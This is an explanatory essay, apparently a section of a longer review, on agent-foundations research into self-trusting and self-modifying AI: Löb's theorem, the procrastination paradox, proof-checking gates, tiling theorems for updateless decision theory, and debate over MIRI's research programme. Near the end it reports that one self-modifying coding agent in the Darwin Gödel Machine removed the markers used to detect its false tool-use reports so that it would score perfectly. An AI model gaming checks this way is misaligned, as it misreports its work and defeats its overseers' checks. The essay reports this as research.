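The procrastination paradox arises when the agent considers waiting. At the next step, its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that a still later self will press it. Either way, the button is eventually pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

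Each version relies on the next one's reasoning, which consists only of relying on the version after that. A deadline would remove the paradox in this example, because the last version before the deadline could not pass the task on. But the initial agent may have no natural deadline to set, and a goal it wants its successors to pursue indefinitely would not have one.

Fallenstein and Soares formalize the agent's reasoning in a theory with the axiom that whatever it proves is true, the same axiom that Löb's theorem rules out. An agent that relies on ZFC, which lacks this axiom, cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a terrible decision. Any way around the obstacle has to let an agent approve safe successors without letting it put off pressing the button.

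The paradox can arise even without proofs. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found that almost the same paradox affects it.

An agent needs some trust in its successor. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that an agent that models its successor's decisions naively cannot rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent. But Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this trust can fail, and it is difficult to avoid both. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without a reason tend to be consistent but reach false conclusions and may put off tasks forever.

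Fallenstein's chain avoids both failures by covering only goals that require an agent to keep something from happening. Any failure at such a goal happens at a definite time, so an agent cannot fail just by waiting forever. "Press the button eventually" is not a goal of this kind, so an agent cannot use the chain to justify waiting.

According to Demski and Garrabrant in 2019, the positive results also applied only to limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which accept any action that meets a set standard. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's main model are satisficers because they accept any action they can prove will achieve the goal. Yudkowsky considered satisficing too weak, but perfect maximization is impossible for an agent with limited computing power. Probabilistic reasoning was harder to handle because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, whereas new axioms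 never invalidate a proof. Demski and colleagues have since sketched results for agents that maximize expected utility.

### What a proof can certify

Much of this work treated proof as an idealisation, but programs that modify themselves only when they have a proof now exist. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes one built around a reflective programming language, in which a program can change the rules a computer uses to run it. Such languages date from the 1980s, but researchers largely moved away from them because it was so hard to establish anything about a program that could change its own meaning. Amin argues that they are now manageable because proof-checking software has become practical at scale and large language models can propose changes together with proofs.

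In Amin's design, anyone or anything may propose a change, including a person, a language model or an automated search. A small checking program, which Amin calls a gate, accepts the change only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets a stated policy. In the main example, the policy requires the changed language to be a conservative extension of the original, so programs that already worked still give the same results.

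One change in the example gives a meaning to expressions that use a number as a function. The expression (2 3 4) then evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate allows this change. Another change would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would evaluate to 6. No valid proof exists for this change, so the gate blocks it before it can take effect.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an initial agent can use a simple proof-checking gate to safely accept changes from a far more capable proposer. The gate also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because it checks a proof for each change and never has to approve a successor's future proofs in advance. People outside the system assume that the checker is sound.

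But then the initial agent has not handed over the power to approve changes. Amin's system allows a gate's policy to change if another gate one level up approves, so each gate depends on a higher one. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

A gate also certifies only what its policy states. The proof for the multiplication rule shows that old programs still work, but not that anyone wanted numbers to multiply or that new programs using the rule will do anything useful. Similarly, a proof that a successor's code never crashes or never exceeds its permissions would not show how the successor will use those permissions.

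To prove that a successor shares its goals, the initial agent would need a formal statement of those goals and axioms about the world that are accurate enough to show what the successor's actions would lead to. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. And if the formal statement is only a proxy for the goal, a valid proof shows only that the successor satisfies the proxy. In Vaid's experiments with coding agents, a checker could have verified a proof that a cheating program would always pass the faulty test.

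## Objections to studying idealised agents, and the move from proof to expected utility

### Real agents do not act on proofs

The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that act only on what they can prove, so it may not apply to people and most AI systems, which act on what seems likely. Researchers began with proofs partly because logicians had already worked out how a formal theory can refer to itself. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, probability theory had no such tools for self-reference until Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed reflective oracles, which let an agent hold beliefs about agents like itself. But a reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that gives a program the output of any program, including its own. Nobody knows how to build one, and an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do doesn't need Vingean reflection.

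In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators*, evidently Demski, reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The commenter would also rather prove that a system as a whole is safe than prove that each of its actions is.

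Demski and colleagues sketched the missing tiling results in March 2025, for agents that maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory. The simpler version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to an observation o by this rule:

π\*(o) = the action a that maximizes E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the agent's policy, u is its utility, and E is the expected value if the agent responds to o with a, calculated from the beliefs it held before observing anything.

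No agent can tile in a world that penalises it for not modifying itself, so Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair. A fair world may penalise an agent for what it does, such as walking east, but not for how it is written, such as in C++ rather than Python. Fairness is enough for UDT 1.1 to tile, because it chooses a whole policy at once and any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. Modification is therefore never strictly better. But this proof reveals little about trust, because choosing the whole policy at once leaves no later decision to be trusted.

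UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In the two-button example, it can press red twice for $5 instead of green twice for $10. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that its other choice is green, and suppose that its present choice does not change this estimate. Since a mixture pays nothing, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is below 1/3. If q is 0.2, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. If a third button counts as green and also rewires the agent to press green the other time, pressing it is worth $10. The agent therefore prefers to modify itself, so UDT 1.0 does not tile.

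A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that such problems do not arise. Demski and colleagues first tried assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. They were dissatisfied because the agent then trusts itself only by assumption, not because of how it makes decisions.

Their main theorem does more. Suppose a robot that observes o can take an action m, which solders its circuits so that it will respond to another observation, o′, with action b. Let m̂ be an imitation of m, in which the robot makes the same movements with the soldering iron but changes nothing. The theorem makes five assumptions:

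1. **Limited self-modification:** each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
2. **Fairness:** m is worth exactly as much as m̂ would be if the robot were going to respond to o′ with b anyway.
3. **Faith in its own choice:** some pair of responses to o and o′ has the highest expected utility. The robot expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its response to o′ will come from the best pair as it would if it knew which response that was.
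4. **Coordination:** the robot is certain that the response to o′ that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
5. **Self-knowledge:** the robot is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this will lead to.

Write V(x, y) for the expected utility of responding to o with x and to o′ with y, and V(x) for the expected utility when only the response to o is given. Let a range over actions that involve no self-modification, and c over all actions. Then:

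- V(m) = V(m̂, b), by fairness.
- V(m̂, b) ≤ the maximum of V(a, b) over a, because m̂ is one of the actions a.
- This is ≤ the maximum of V(a, c) over a and c, because b is one of the actions c.
- This is ≤ the maximum over a of V(a, the response to o′ in the best pair), by faith in its own choice.
- This equals the maximum over a of V(a, the response to o′ that UDT 1.0 selects), by coordination.
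- This equals the maximum of V(a) over a, by self-knowledge. The robot already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so supposing that it does adds nothing.

So some action without self-modification is at least as good as m. The robot reaches this conclusion without working out what it will do at o′, as Vingean reflection requires. The two-button example violates the coordination assumption, because green belongs to the best pair but red looks better on its own.

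The expected values in the proof come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent in the procrastination paradox expects its later self to press the button, so it sees no reason to modify itself, but it never presses the button.

### How much the assumptions require

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's faith in its own choice is a strong assumption. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose, but it has to know how good the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the principle behind Vingean reflection. An agent that overestimates its future choices also satisfies the assumption, so overconfidence can produce the same trust as good judgement.

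The limit on self-modification is also severe. The theorem covers changes to one response at a time, but building a successor changes the response to nearly every observation. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit but not to remove it entirely for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

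*Communication & Trust*, a 2025 follow-up, relaxes a different assumption. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the follow-up, any action can have some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. This seems closer to the situation of an embedded agent, which could damage itself while doing something else, but Demski considers it only an incremental improvement.

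The proof also requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 how probabilities can refer to themselves in this way without contradiction, but their system is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues hope to replace it with logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to statements before working out whether they are true.

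The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument assumes that the bookmaker can see every logical consequence of what both sides know. Such a bookmaker could exploit any agent with limited computing power, so logical induction requires only that the agent resist exploitation by traders that run efficiently. A logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities and treats them as prices at which traders can bet. No efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

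Logical induction is hard to combine with UDT, which acts on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to think. Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show how an agent might avoid being bound by such beliefs. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay the $10 if the chance of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw, because a policy of paying gains $50 on average and costs at most $10.

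UDT therefore uses new information when the predictor's reasoning takes that information into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of further thinking in the same way, so that it abandons its poor early beliefs unless it has a good reason to keep them. They do not yet know how to guarantee this. One difficulty is that an agent's "observation" would have to include all of its current beliefs, and a statement listing those probabilities is longer than any statement the agent has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with this problem, but the tiling theorem that Demski and colleagues hope to build on it is still a conjecture.

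Demski has since given UDT a lower priority. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research for an AI safety training programme, sets out a plan to model human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and to study when one should trust the other. Both inductors would update on what they learn in the ordinary way, so the difficulty with early beliefs matters less. The plan has not yet produced a theorem, but it directly addresses trust between humans and AI, whereas the 2025 theorem is about an agent that trusts itself.

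### Whether there is a theory to find

More realistic assumptions will not help much if agency has no simple theory. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this doubt in September 2018 when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness" (quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*). A short equation gives the momentum of any object. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful concept, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. If intelligence is like fitness, theorems about ideal agents may reveal little about the successors that people build.

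The comparison with fitness only partly supports the sceptics. Biologists can't derive a whale from the theory of natural selection, but the theory explains why whales have the parts they do, and population genetics is highly mathematical. A general theory of agency could similarly be useful without predicting any particular system in detail. It is harder to say whether such a theory would be useful enough to make a successor trustworthy, since an engineer has to trust one particular system.

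One reader answered Ngo with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group believes that planets follow a simple rule and starts with circles, while the other believes that the world is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Ngo replied that planetary motion happens to be easy to formalise, and that people who want to know, for example, what makes a start-up succeed learn more from trying things than from elegant equations.

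Ngo, the best-known critic of the mindset, later wrote in a comment under *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held something very close to the view he had criticised. He now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defends the field's lack of experiments. He says it studies a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods, and compares it to the theory of computation, much of which existed before computers did. An anonymous critic replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models are available to study, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of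 agency that doesn't describe either.

Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work he did not have one, and he thought it might take a few more. Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the discussion, had predicted, apparently correctly, that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting data from the kind of distribution AIXI uses, which favours short programs. This is some evidence that idealised models of learning apply to real systems, but it concerns prediction rather than trust.

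### Successors that come from training and testing

The theory might also arrive too late. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best recent work, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. It described the reviewers' overall verdict as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since become the basis of the leading AI systems.

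Open Philanthropy was uncertain about its assessment of the research direction. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Logical induction, one of the five results and the basis of Demski's current plan, was still unpublished, so no outside academic reviewed it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It later increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

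AI systems can already modify themselves without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof with tests. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50% by changing only the software around its language model.

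Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle but is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Zhang and colleagues also asked the system to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. They caught this by examining the code, which would be harder with a successor more capable than its examiners. MATS gives Demski's more general argument that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. If so, a good test record is weaker evidence about a successor than about a bridge.

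A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators* suggested keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the system it trains become more capable, which might avoid some of the difficulty of full self-improvement. The reply was that when people do not understand the algorithm a system has learned, they cannot rule out agents inside it that have their own views about self-improvement. Proofs about what training eventually produces would not settle this, because interesting systems take too long to reach that point.

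MIRI has moved away from this research. By its account, agent foundations was its main focus from 2013, and it turned to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017–2020. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority" as it shifted towards public communication. Its leaders had come to doubt that agent foundations would produce significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. Later that year he wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

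This shows what MIRI came to expect, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. One employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Short timelines are a reason to doubt any slow research programme, but they don't make the alternatives more likely to work.

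Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science more than to engineering, since its purpose is to make researchers less confused about how agents work. They never presented their puzzles as a list of ways AI systems will fail, and they do not expect a system to break down because of Löb's theorem, for example. This answers the complaint that no real system acts on proofs, but it also makes the work harder to evaluate, because nobody can point to a failure it has prevented.

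Demski still wants the research to produce practical advice. He argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that this argument must make its assumptions clear but need not be a proof. He thinks tiling results are far from giving engineers any advice that isn't obvious. In the meantime, he tries to guess what that advice would be, hoping to find ideas that researchers can test on current AI systems.
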